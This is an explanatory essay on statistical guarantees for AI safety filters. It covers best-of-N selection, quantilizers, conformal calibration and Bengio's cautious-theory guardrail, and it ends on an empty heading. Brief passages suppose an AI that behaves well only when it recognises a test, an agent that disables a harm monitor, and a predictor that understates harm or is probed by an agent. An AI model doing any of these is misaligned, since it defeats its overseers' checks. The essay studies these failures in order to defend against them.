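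On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell as the number of sampled outputs, N, increased when the highest-scoring output was picked. With InferenceTimePessimism, accuracy levelled off instead. The method's guarantee covers average quality relative to the best outputs and depends on the predictor's error, ε, so an operator who does not know that error cannot use the guarantee to calculate a limit on harm.

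### A bound that needs no accurate predictor

If each candidate is harmful with probability p, any rule for choosing among N candidates releases a harmful one with probability at most Np, even if the predictor always ranks the most dangerous candidate first. This is because the filter can release a harmful candidate only if the set contains one, and the chance that it does is at most the sum of the candidates' individual chances of being harmful.

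Unlike p^N, the bound Np holds even if the candidates depend on each other or p varies between requests, as long as the average of p is known. However, Np gets worse with every extra sample. With five candidates, it is 100% for p = 0.2, which makes it useless, and 0.5% for p = 0.001. For five candidates and p = 0.001, p^N is one in a thousand trillion, so nearly all of the difference between the two guarantees depends on trusting the predictor and assuming independence.

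Knowing f tightens the bound. If the filter releases only candidates that the predictor accepts, the probability of harm is at most Npf, whatever rule chooses among the accepted ones. With f = 0.1, the 0.5% bound falls to 0.05%. But this tighter bound requires measuring f, and measuring it again when the generator changes. If the agent writes new candidates after reading feedback, as in SafePred, p may also differ between attempts. Np must then be replaced by the sum of the separate probabilities, and testing only first attempts does not measure the probabilities for later ones.

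Jessica Taylor described a related rule in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks the generator's possible outputs by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the generator would produce each one. Picking from the top fifth makes any output at most five times as likely as sampling directly from the generator would, so the probability of harm is at most 5p, or p/q in general. The expected damage also grows by a factor of at most 1/q, so the bound still works when some harms are much worse than others.

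For q = 1/N, this equals the Np bound, but the quantilizer has a higher expected score. The highest of five samples is at the 83rd percentile on average, whereas a random pick from the top fifth is at the 90th. No rule that makes each output at most N times as likely as in the original sampling has a higher expected score than the quantilizer.

A system can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 100 candidates and picking at random from the 20 with the highest scores. On average, 100p of the candidates are harmful. Even if all of these are in the top 20, the chance of picking one is at most 100p/20, which is again 5p. If the system instead picks the highest-scoring candidate, the bound is 100p. In the earlier example with the unreliable top 1%, picking at random from the top 20 causes harm in 6.3% of requests, while picking the highest-scoring candidate causes harm in 33%.

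A quantilizer relies on a generator that is already fairly safe. If the probability p that the generator produces a harmful command is 20%, a limit of five times p is 100%, so it allows harm every time. The risk also accumulates over a task. If p is 0.001 and an agent picks from the top fifth at each of 100 steps, the probability of harm is at most 0.5% per step and at most 50% over the whole task.

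## Bounds calibrated on past cases

The bounds in the previous section depend on p and f, which an operator has to estimate. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for limiting error rates, does not require either estimate. It ranks a new case's score among those of past cases with known outcomes and sets the filter's threshold at a chosen rank.

### Setting a threshold by rank

Suppose a company has records of 99 harmful commands that its disk agent proposed. The outcome predictor gives each one a safety score from 0 to 1, and the company wants at most 10% of future harmful commands to pass the filter. It chooses a threshold the way Hammar and colleagues choose theirs for abstention. It sorts the scores in ascending order and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where n is the number of recorded cases and ε is the tolerated error rate. Here that is the 90th smallest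 score, and the filter accepts only commands that score higher.

The proof is also the same. If the next harmful command is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has a 10% chance of landing among the ten highest and passing.

This argument assumes that the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card affects which ones can follow. The commands would not be exchangeable if the first 99 came from last year's generator and the 100th from its successor.

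The bound doesn't require an accurate predictor. If the predictor gave random scores, the filter would still pass only 10% of harmful commands, but it would also reject 90% of harmless ones. The number of past cases limits how strict the bound can be. An error rate of 10% requires at least nine cases, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer, the filter has to reject every command.

Conformal prediction usually produces a set of answers. The score measures how badly an answer fits the question, and the threshold is set using the scores of correct answers to past questions. For a new question, the set contains every answer that scores at or below the threshold, so it includes the correct one with at least 90% probability. The sets are larger when the model is more uncertain.

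The 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. For any one set of 99, the true rate is typically within about three percentage points of 10%, but for about 6% of such sets it is above 15%. A stronger, two-level guarantee limits both the error rate and the chance that the rate exceeds that limit because of an unlucky calibration set.

### Calibrating the sampling process

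Nobody can score every possible text. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, therefore calibrated the process that samples texts. Their system draws one response at a time, up to a fixed maximum, and builds a set as follows:

1. A rejection rule discards the response if its estimated quality is below a threshold λ₂, or if it overlaps too much (more than λ₁) with a response already in the set. The quality estimate can be the probability that the language model gave to the response.
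2. The system adds any other response to the set.
3. A stopping rule ends the sampling once a confidence score for the whole set reaches λ₃.

In one of their applications, a model writes reports on chest X-rays. A report is acceptable if its findings match those of an expert radiologist. In their illustration, the first two reports each mention a condition that the patient does not have, and the third is acceptable, so the system should not stop before the third.

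The guarantee has two levels:

P( P(the set contains an acceptable response | calibration data) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over new prompts, and the outer one is over the draw of the calibration data. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the developers can be 95% confident that at least 90% of new prompts will get a set with an acceptable response. Quach and colleagues assume that old and new prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, a stricter condition than exchangeability.

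A method called Learn Then Test finds suitable thresholds. For each combination of the three thresholds, it tests the hypothesis that the true failure rate is above ε, and it keeps only the combinations for which it can reject this hypothesis using the calibration data. Suppose there are 200 past prompts and the target ε is 10%. A single combination passes if it has at most 12 failures (6%). If the developers try 20 combinations, there is a greater chance that one passes by luck, so the simplest correction lowers the limit to eight failures for each. Sometimes no combination passes, and the system then rejects the task or falls back on a trivial solution.

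This clearly improves on p^N. The developers measure how often all the samples fail together rather than calculating it from one sample's failure rate, so the method allows for shared mistakes. But the guarantee covers only the case where every sample fails. A radiologist can read three reports and choose one, whereas a disk agent has to run a single command from a set that may include harmful ones.

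### Separate limits for sampling and filtering

Wang, Fan and Wang (2025) point out in *SAFER* that, for some questions, no practical number of samples will include an acceptable answer. Their system first calibrates the number of samples and then the filter, with a separate error limit for each.

In the first stage, the developers draw up to M answers to each past question and count the questions for which none of the first s answers is acceptable. They use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate an upper confidence limit on the true rate, which is the highest rate still compatible with the count. Suppose there are 200 past questions and the maximum allowed rate, α, is 10%. If none of the first five answers is acceptable for 18 questions, the measured rate is 9%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 13%, which exceeds α. If none of the first ten is acceptable for 12 questions,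 the upper limit is 9.6%, so the system will draw ten answers to every new question.

If even M samples do not bring the upper limit below α, SAFER abstains for the whole application, before any new question arrives. If all ten answers sampled for a new question are unacceptable, the system cannot detect this, and the filtered set will contain no acceptable answer. Such cases count towards the 10%.

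The second stage uses only the 188 past questions with at least one acceptable answer among the ten. It removes answers whose uncertainty is above a threshold. An answer's uncertainty is the sum of −log p over its words or word parts, where p is the probability the model gave to each, so long answers tend to look more uncertain than short ones. The threshold is the strictest one for which (m + 1)/(188 + 1) ≤ β, where m is the number of these questions that lose all their acceptable answers. For β = 5%, m can be at most eight.

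The two limits combine to α + β − αβ. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, with both limits at 5%, the combined limit was 9.75%, and the average failure rates of five language models ranged from 7.7% to 8.9%. With β raised to 40%, the combined limit was 43% and the rates ranged from 41.0% to 42.3%, so the bound is fairly tight.

Wang and colleagues state the combined limit with 95% confidence, but their second-stage rule limits only the average over calibration sets. In the first of these tests, the model with a failure rate of 8.9% had a reported spread of 1.3 points, so some runs probably exceeded 9.75%. Small test sets may account for part of the spread.

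### Acting, asking or retraining

An agent or robot has to turn a set of candidates into one action. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a way to do this for robots, called uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS). UPS builds on the uncalibrated policy steering of Wu and colleagues, in which a vision-language model uses predicted outcomes to pick a movement.

At each decision, the robot's control program samples ten courses of action. A single output of the program covers a movement too short to tell the outcomes apart, so a world model predicts the next images and the program generates the next movement from them. The two alternate until the end of the subtask. One vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words, and the system merges descriptions with the same meaning. Another model then answers a multiple-choice question about which outcome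 fits the user's instruction, with the K predicted outcomes and "none of the above" as options.

The extra option helps only if the model gives it a realistic probability. Suppose the user asks for a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten samples put it in the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the model strongly prefers that hole and ignores the possibility that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues instead have it list the possible intentions θ with their probabilities, then judge each option under each intention. The final probability of an option y is

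P(y) = Σ P(y | θ) · P(θ), summed over all intentions θ.

If the model puts 0.8 on a right-handed user and 0.2 on a left-handed one, "none of the above" receives about 0.2.

The calibration set consists of 80 tasks with two or three decisions each. Decisions within a task are not exchangeable, because each depends on what the robot did before, but whole tasks can be. Each task therefore gets a single score:

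κ = 1 − (the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option at any decision in the task).

For an error rate of 15%, the threshold is the 69th smallest of the 80 scores. If that score is 0.9, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.1 at each decision. Since κ reflects the worst moment of the task, in at least 85% of new tasks the sets contain all the correct options at every decision. KnowNo, an earlier method for language-model planners, requires the set to contain at least one correct option, but Yuan and colleagues require all of them so that the robot shows the user every plausible reading of a vague request.

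The set then determines what the robot does:

- **One outcome.** The robot carries out the corresponding action.
- **Two or more options.** The robot asks the user a question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and repeats the multiple-choice step until one option remains.
- **Only "none of the above".** The robot asks a person to take over by remote control, and later uses the recording for retraining.

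Retraining leaves the original control program unchanged and adds a small model that predicts a correction to the robot's movements. When a classifier judges the correction relevant, half of the later samples include it. Retraining changes the robot's proposals, so Yuan and colleagues then recalibrate.

They tested the method on three tasks: placing a nut on a peg in simulation and, with a real robot arm, placing a cup in one of two bins and inserting a table leg into one of two holes. Each test had 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. In the cup task, the control program alone succeeded in 14 of 40 trials. The filters performed as follows:

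| System | Right action | Justified request for help | Wrong action | Unnecessary request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated filter | 26 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| UPS before retraining | 30 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| UPS after retraining | 34 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Calibration reduced wrong actions from ten to three. Most of the difference came from ambiguous instructions, where the uncalibrated filter chose wrongly in eight of 20 trials and UPS in two. Yuan and colleagues report a gain of 30 percentage points over uncalibrated steering on ambiguous instructions. In the cup task, half of that gain came from calibration and questions, and the other half from retraining.

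Retraining raised the success rate from 75% to 85%, but the number of trials with a wrong action rose from three to six. The retrained robot never asked a person to take over. The increase in wrong actions could be chance with such small numbers, but it matters if a wrong action does damage, because a request for help and a broken cup lower the success rate equally.

Yuan and colleagues say the final 85% success rate supports their theorem. However, 34 successes in 40 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 94%, and the other two tasks fell slightly short of the target. The test instructions also came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about new wording.

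Their way of scoring options kept coverage at or above 85% in all three tasks with relatively few questions. Having the model reason step by step before giving probabilities often led to questions in nearly 100% of cases, because the model treated almost every case as ambiguous. UPS also required less human effort than two established methods of collecting corrections. In the cup task, people intervened in 6% of steps with UPS, 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when disagreement among several control programs triggered the request. For the table leg, the rates were 5%, 6% and 26%.

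The theorem assumes that the descriptions match what the actions would do. If the world model predicts that the cup will land in the bin but it falls on the floor, the robot can choose the correct description and still fail. The guarantee therefore covers the choice among predicted outcomes, and failures caused by wrong predictions add to the 15%.

### How many samples precede an unsafe one

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) study how many responses a model can generate before it produces an unsafe one. They define the time-to-unsafe-sampling T for a given prompt as the number of responses generated up to and including the first that an auditing program labels unsafe. In one of their examples, a user asks for a joke that would make their grandfather laugh. The first few jokes may be harmless, but with enough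 attempts the model may produce one that demeans a minority.

The method gives each prompt x a lower limit L(x) such that T ≥ L(x) for at least 90% of new prompts. If L(x) is 20 and the bound holds, the first 19 responses are all safe. A filter that draws at most 19 candidates for that prompt then releases nothing unsafe, however it chooses among them. This resembles the bound Np, but the number of candidates allowed depends on the prompt.

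The practical difficulty is that unsafe responses can be as rare as one in a million. If a prompt produces ten safe responses and the budget runs out, the researchers know only that T is above ten. Medical statisticians have the same problem when patients leave a trial before it ends. Davidov and colleagues adapt a solution from that field:

1. A model predicts from the prompt when the first unsafe response is likely to occur.
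2. The researchers decide how many responses to sample for each calibration prompt before they see any of them.
3. They estimate how often the predicted limit is too high, using only prompts with enough samples to check it. If a prompt had a one in four chance of getting enough samples, it counts four times, to stand in for similar prompts that did not.
4. They choose the highest limits for which the estimated error rate stays below 10%.

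The guarantee holds even if the prediction model is poor or successive responses to one prompt depend on each other, but the prompts must be drawn independently from the same distribution.

The theorem also subtracts a margin of √((2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ) / n) from the 90%, where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest weight a prompt can have. With 10,000 prompts, γ = 10 and 95% confidence, the margin is about 25 points, which lowers the proven level to about 65%. To keep the weights small, Davidov and colleagues therefore cap them and adjust how the sampling budget is distributed. In tests with Llama 3.2 on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, they found their limits more informative and more reliable than those of simpler methods.

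### Reusing the calibration data for training

Developers normally keep calibration data separate from training data. In *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) use the same labelled cases for both and try to correct for the overlap.

A classifier labels each candidate harmless or harmful. The labelled cases show how often it gives each label to harmless and harmful candidates, and Bayes' rule converts these frequencies into the probability that a candidate labelled harmless is harmful. With the earlier figures of p = 0.2, f = 0.1 and t = 0.9, this probability is pf/a, or 2.7%. The system chooses among candidates whose probability of harm is below a threshold the user sets. If there are none, it takes a default action, such as braking or refusing to answer.

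After training on these cases, the classifier will do better on them than on new ones. Kim and colleagues therefore look at a small neighbourhood of radius ξ around each of the classifier's outputs. A harmful case counts as accepted if any point in its neighbourhood would give the label "harmless", and a harmless case counts as accepted only if every point would. Suppose this gives f a range of 0.05 to 0.15 and lowers t to 0.85. The formula uses the high value of f in the numerator and the low value in the denominator, so the probability of harm becomes 0.03 / (0.01 + 0.68), or 4.3%. With a threshold of 3%, the system would no longer release the candidate.

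The guarantee has four main premises:

- The labelled cases are sufficiently similar to future ones.
- The classifier gives similar outputs for similar inputs, and ξ is large enough to cover the difference.
- The user supplies the correct overall rate of harm, p.
- The labels are correct.

The second premise is hard to check for language models, since changing one word from "active" to "inactive" can decide whether a deletion is harmful. In the language test, a small model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, the classifier judged them, and the system picked at random among those that passed. The share of harmful answers stayed below the chosen threshold at every setting, but another learned model supplied the labels, so the result applies only to harm as that model labels it. In a navigation test, where a simulator can check for collisions, Kim and colleagues report three collisions in ten million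 actions, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 for a standard method of similar performance.

They also prove that, for an error rate α, the framework requires at most A · α^(−d) labelled cases, where A is a constant and d is the number of dimensions of the input. With ten dimensions, halving the error rate multiplies this limit by 1,024. For text, d is usually far larger, so the limit is too large to be useful.

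### Calibrating selection along with prediction

An error limit for single candidates does not carry over to the candidate that a filter releases. Suppose p = 0.2, f = 0.1 and t = 0.9 as before, but all five candidates are harmful for one request in five and none is harmful for the rest. Then 2.7% of the candidates that pass are harmful. But for a request with five harmful candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 41% if the predictor's errors are independent. The filter therefore releases a harmful action in 8.2% of requests, and 9.3% of the actions it releases are harmful.

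Choosing the highest-scoring candidate adds another error, because it favours candidates whose scores are too high. A bound that held for all candidates simultaneously would cover whichever one the filter selects, but a conformal threshold does not provide such a bound, so developers have to include the selection step in the calibration.

Suppose the filter picks the highest-scoring of five commands and runs it only if its score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the developers generate and select commands in the same way for 999 past requests. They check whether each selected command would cause harm, and record its score if it would and zero if it would not. For a limit of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest of these numbers. A new request then leads to harm with probability at most 1%, provided it is exchangeable with the past ones. This bound holds even if the candidates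 share flaws or the predictor misses the same errors that the generator makes, because the past requests contain these failures at the same rate. If the developers change the generator or the number of samples, they have to calibrate again.

This works because a stricter threshold can only turn a released action into an abstention. If the system instead releases the first candidate that passes, a stricter threshold can also change which action it releases. For example, if a harmless command with a score of 0.6 comes before a harmful one with 0.9, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 releases the harmful command instead of the harmless one. For this rule, the developers have to test each threshold separately, as Quach and colleagues do.

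Most of the work is finding out what each selected command would do. Showing with 95% confidence that harm occurs in fewer than one request in a thousand takes about 3,000 requests without a harmful release. Each command can be run on a copy of the servers, or experts or another model can judge it. If the judge also takes "active" to mean unfinished, it will label the deletion of the backups harmless, and the limit will be calibrated without counting such deletions as harm.

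### New tasks, attackers and hidden groups

Suppose the company adds a new storage system that accounts for 5% of alerts. The old limit of 1% still applies to the other 95%, but the filter might fail on every new alert, raising the overall failure rate to about 6%. DreamGuard's false alarms exceeded their target in the same way on benchmarks other than the one used to calibrate it. Developers can reweight the old cases if they know how much more common each kind has become, as Davidov and colleagues do for prompts with too few samples, but reweighting cannot help with a storage system absent from the records.

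An attacker who chooses the prompt breaks the assumption that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data. A filter that fails on 1% of ordinary prompts satisfies a 1% limit, but an attacker who finds one of those prompts can use it repeatedly. Even 100 random attempts have a 63% chance of finding one. Davidov and colleagues mention attackers who revise a prompt after each refusal, and their method allows for this within one sequence of attempts, but the sequences must still come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Calibrating on recorded attacks therefore gives a limit only for attackers who behave like the recorded ones, and real attackers will adapt once the filter is in use.

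The third problem arises even when nothing changes. Suppose 5% of requests involve backups, and the filter causes harm in 18% of these and in 0.1% of all others. The average is 1%, so the guarantee holds despite the 18% rate for backups. Davidov and colleagues vary their limits by prompt, but their 90% figure is also an average over prompts. In the cup task, the retrained robot's error rate was 15% overall, with 10% on clear instructions and 20% on ambiguous ones.

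The company can calibrate each group separately if it has enough cases. Of 1,000 past requests, only about 50 would involve backups, and a limit of 1% requires at least 99. Until the company collected more, it would have to accept a limit of about 2% or have the filter abstain on every backup request. Someone must also identify each group in advance, and directories whose names the model misreads are a much less obvious group than backup commands.

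## Bounds from the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues aim to limit the risk of each action in its own situation, whereas a calibrated limit is an average over requests. Their system keeps many theories of how the world works and weights each by how well it fits the evidence. It rejects an action if its chance of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible theory. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio explains that the check happens before every action because tests before release are only spot checks, and an AI system might recognise a test and behave well only during it.

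### A committee with one correct member

Bengio and colleagues introduce the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world, and all the theories fit the data equally well. One of them is correct, but nobody knows which. When someone proposes an action, each member states the probability that it will cause harm. If only the member with the correct theory expects harm, the average of the answers is too low. The highest answer is at least as high as the correct member's, so it can't be too low.

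Some theories are more plausible than others. A Bayesian system gives each theory a prior weight before any data arrive. It then multiplies each weight by the probability of the actual observations under that theory, and rescales all the weights to add up to one.

Suppose the disk agent's filter has two theories about the directory /backups/active/. The "unfinished" theory, with 96% of the weight, is that it holds incomplete copies, so deleting it causes harm with probability 0.01. The "only copy" theory, with 4%, is that it holds the only restore points, so the probability is 0.99. The weighted average is 0.049, so a filter that uses the average with a threshold of 0.05 would allow the deletion. A filter that uses the more cautious theory with the same threshold would block it.

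### The result for independent data

In the simpler of the two main results, the system multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts for an action, then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. For the deletion, the products are 0.0096 for "unfinished" and 0.0396 for "only copy", so the system takes its estimate of 0.99 from "only copy".

Bengio and colleagues prove that, after some finite number of observations, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The proof has three conditions:

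- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The theories can be listed one by one (the list may be infinite), and no two of them describe the same distribution.
- The list includes the true theory, with a prior weight above zero.

Under these conditions, the true theory has more weight than any other from some point on. After that, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm than the true one.

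The theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes. If "only copy" is correct but has just 0.9% of the weight so far, its product is 0.0089, less than the 0.0099 for "unfinished", so the system estimates the risk at 0.01. The true theory gains weight slowly against a rival that predicts almost the same observations, and these two theories may differ little in their predictions until someone needs a backup. An agent's observations are also rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next.

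### A bound for every action at every time

The stronger result, Proposition 4.5 in the paper, does not need independent data. The system ranks the theories by weight, from highest to lowest. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The theories it keeps form the plausible set.

Let δ be the failure allowance, the accepted chance that the bound fails. If

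α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability that any theory in the plausible set predicts. This holds at every time and for every action.

The true theory must still be on the list with a prior weight above zero, and the system must calculate the weights exactly. Every theory must give a definite probability of harm for each action. Observations may depend on each other and on the agent's earlier actions, and conditions may change over time, as long as the true theory describes these dependencies and changes.

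For a prior weight of 0.01 on the true theory and a failure allowance of 5%, α must be below 0.0005. The proof works as follows:

1. One divided by the true theory's weight starts at 1/0.01, or 100.
2. New evidence does not increase this number on average.
3. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that does not increase on average has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value, here 2,000.
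4. With probability at least 95%, the true theory's weight therefore stays above 1/2,000, or 0.0005, forever.
5. The weights of all theories add up to one, so any theory with a weight of at least α is in the plausible set.

Bengio and colleagues compare the number in step 1 to a share price. If the price had more than a one in twenty chance of rising twentyfold, an investor could make money on average by buying the share and waiting, which step 2 rules out.

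None of these steps refers to a particular action, so the bound covers all candidates at once. If the true theory is in the plausible set, the selected action's risk is within the threshold, whether the filter chose from five candidates or 5,000 and whatever rule it used. This holds even if the candidates share flaws. A conformal threshold set on single candidates loses its guarantee under this kind of selection.

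The 5% is the chance that misleading evidence ever causes the system to drop the true theory from the set. This chance does not grow with the number of actions, but if the true theory is dropped, the filter may underestimate the risk of many actions at once. The permitted risk still adds up over a task, as with a quantilizer. At a threshold of 0.1, an agent that takes 25 actions exactly at the limit has a 93% chance of causing harm.

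### What the bound costs

The guarantee can fail if the true theory is missing, even when one of the remaining theories overstates the danger. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories biased in opposite directions. Suppose one theory gives heads a 70% probability and the other 30%, with equal prior weight. After 45 heads and 55 tails, the 30% theory has about 4,800 times the weight of the 70% theory. With α = 0.0005, the 70% theory drops out of the plausible set. If heads stands for harm, the filter then estimates the risk at 30% when it is really 50%. More tosses do not fix this, because the weights keep swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

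A longer list is more likely to include the truth, but it usually leaves less prior weight for each theory. If the prior weight halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down, a true theory 100 bits long has a prior weight of about 8 × 10^(−31). For the same failure allowance, α would then have to be below 4 × 10^(−32). A smaller α lets more theories into the plausible set, and any of them can block an action. Even with α = 0.0005, the set can contain almost 1,400 theories when the leading one has half the weight. The operator must also choose α without knowing which theory is true.

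A filter that relies on the most cautious plausible theory may reject everything, because some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. For example, a theory might predict that compressing old logs corrupts the database. If the filter therefore blocks compression, the system never observes the result that would refute the theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. In this case, an administrator could compress the logs while the system observes the result.

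Exact weights also cannot be computed for any realistic list of theories, and finding the plausible set is much harder than estimating the weights. The proposed solution is to train neural networks to make the estimates. Bengio argues that such estimates can approach the exact weights as computing power grows, without unlimited data, so more computation could make the system safer. More computation would reduce estimation errors, but it would not add a theory missing from the list. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit the errors that remain.

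### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a small game where a computer can calculate all the weights exactly. In each episode, an agent chooses one of ten actions at each step, for up to 25 steps. Each action has ten features that are either on or off, and its reward is the number of "on" features that appear on a hidden list, plus random noise. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible lists, and each is one theory with the same prior weight.

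If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the "bandit" explodes and the episode ends, which the researchers count as a death. They set the limit close to the average reward of the best action, so in a typical episode, taking that action causes an explosion about half the time. The agent prefers actions with high expected rewards, which are also the dangerous ones. At every step, a guardrail forbids actions whose estimated probability of harm is above a threshold C. If it forbids all ten actions, the episode ends without a death.

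The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes.

| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | Uses the correct hidden list, which a real filter could not know | Almost no deaths at low C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Average | Weighted average over all theories | No deaths at low C; frequent deaths at higher C, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
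| Independent-data bound | Theory with the largest product of weight and harm | Very cautious, with few deaths and little reward |
| Plausible set | Highest estimate in the plausible set | Depends strongly on α |

With α close to 0, the plausible-set guardrail rejected almost every action, even at higher values of C. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Taking more risk increased the reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 the highest values of α began to reduce it because so many episodes ended early.

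The true theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a failure allowance of 5% would require α below about 0.00005. When α is above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing in this game. The settings that allowed the agent a reasonable reward therefore probably had no useful guarantee.

In a separate test, the agent chose actions at random, with no guardrail and no deaths. At larger values of α, the plausible-set estimate was at or above the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. But it was usually too low for actions with a true risk of 50%. It did well overall because of less dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters less.

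The experiment shows how much useful activity the bound can prevent even under ideal conditions. It does not test what happens when the true theory is missing or the weights are only estimates.

### Tampering with the record of harm

A system that learns about harm from records could confuse harm with the record of it. Suppose a monitoring program logs every failed restore on the database server. Harm could mean that a restore failed (the "occurred" theory) or that the log contains a failure (the "recorded" theory). As long as the monitor works, both theories predict the same observations, so more data doesn't change their relative weight.

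Bengio and colleagues point out that if recording fails, the filter could approve harmful actions that leave no record. For example, if a restore fails and nothing appears in the log, the data match the "recorded" theory and count against the "occurred" theory, which is the one people care about. The "occurred" theory may then lose so much weight that it drops out of the plausible set.

The bound offers some protection before that happens. With a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the plausible set until the first recording failure. If tampering with the log counts as harm under the "occurred" theory, the filter can block the agent's first attempt to disable the monitor and any later attempts until one succeeds. Blocking these attempts does not prevent the monitor from failing by accident, which would shift the weights in the same way.

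### A predictor with no stake in outcomes

A neural network that estimates the weights might itself develop goals and understate harm to achieve them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train a predictor that is unlikely to do this. The predictor is the core of Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. The paper contains proofs and informal arguments but no experiments.

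The predictor receives a statement in ordinary language, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. Its training has to meet three main requirements:

- Every record in the training data is either a fact, such as a measurement or a proven result, or a report that someone said something. Whether the speaker was right is a separate unknown that the predictor has to estimate. This is meant to make it explain human claims and goals instead of imitating them.
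- The training objective reaches its minimum only when the predictor's answers match the Bayesian probabilities for a fixed set of data.
- Training never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens as a result of its answers.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates why the last requirement matters with the example of a World Cup player who predicts that Brazil will lose and then deliberately loses the match to make the prediction come true. The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but those effects must not influence its training.

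Bengio and colleagues also state this requirement mathematically, as a rule that training must treat futures the same way if they are equally likely beforehand. In their example, a point moves left or right along a line, and the published prediction affects which way it goes. A predictor that treats left and right as mirror images cannot steer the point to +5 from both sides. It could still steer the point to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The requirement applies to the training process, and ordinary errors may still make the trained predictor treat the two sides differently.

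Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of a specified harm compared with withholding the answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

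This guardrail is less cautious than the plausible-set filter because it uses a single probability averaged over all theories, like the second guardrail in the bandit game. In the disk example, it would estimate the risk of the deletion at about 0.05, although the risk is 0.99 under one theory. The 2026 paper therefore measures safety against the Bayesian probabilities and gives no bound on the true risk.

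### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of the specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never releasing an answer. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into bands with similar training error. The theorem is

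chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in ten thousand at every stage of training. The proof is a short calculation, so the result depends on whether R and C are small.

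Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot causes serious harm only if its guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). They present this as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. Still, the calculation has the same weakness as the bound p^N, because a single false belief, such as that flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors together.

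Bengio and colleagues' framework requires training to include a minimum share of questions about harm, which should help expose such a belief. But they acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the training error. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences, so any increase would have to come from an accidental correlation. Neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would disprove a claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

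The paper also leaves these points unproved:

- The guardrail might be unsafe even with perfect Bayesian probabilities, because many releases that each add a little risk can add up to a large one.
- The training data might contain too little information about a hazard for the predictor to recognise it.
- The step that separates facts from claims exists only as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm.

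Bengio and colleagues also offer a weaker result for readers who doubt that C is small. With unlimited computation, the predictor's estimates approach the Bayesian probabilities, and using the predictor with the guardrail is as safe as using those probabilities with it. This result assumes that training converges and that the guardrail is safe when given the exact Bayesian probabilities. It does not cover a predictor whose training stops before convergence.

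LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) quotes the organisation's research director, Iulian Serban, calling Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring and guarding advanced AI systems. The same statement says the safety case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The theorem does not cover honest one-off mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents built on top of the predictor. For the disk agent, one honest mistake about the backups is enough to lose the database. The paper also leaves out adversarial queries, which matter if the supervised agent searches for actions whose risk the predictor underestimates.

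### Whether anyone can ensure that the true theory is included

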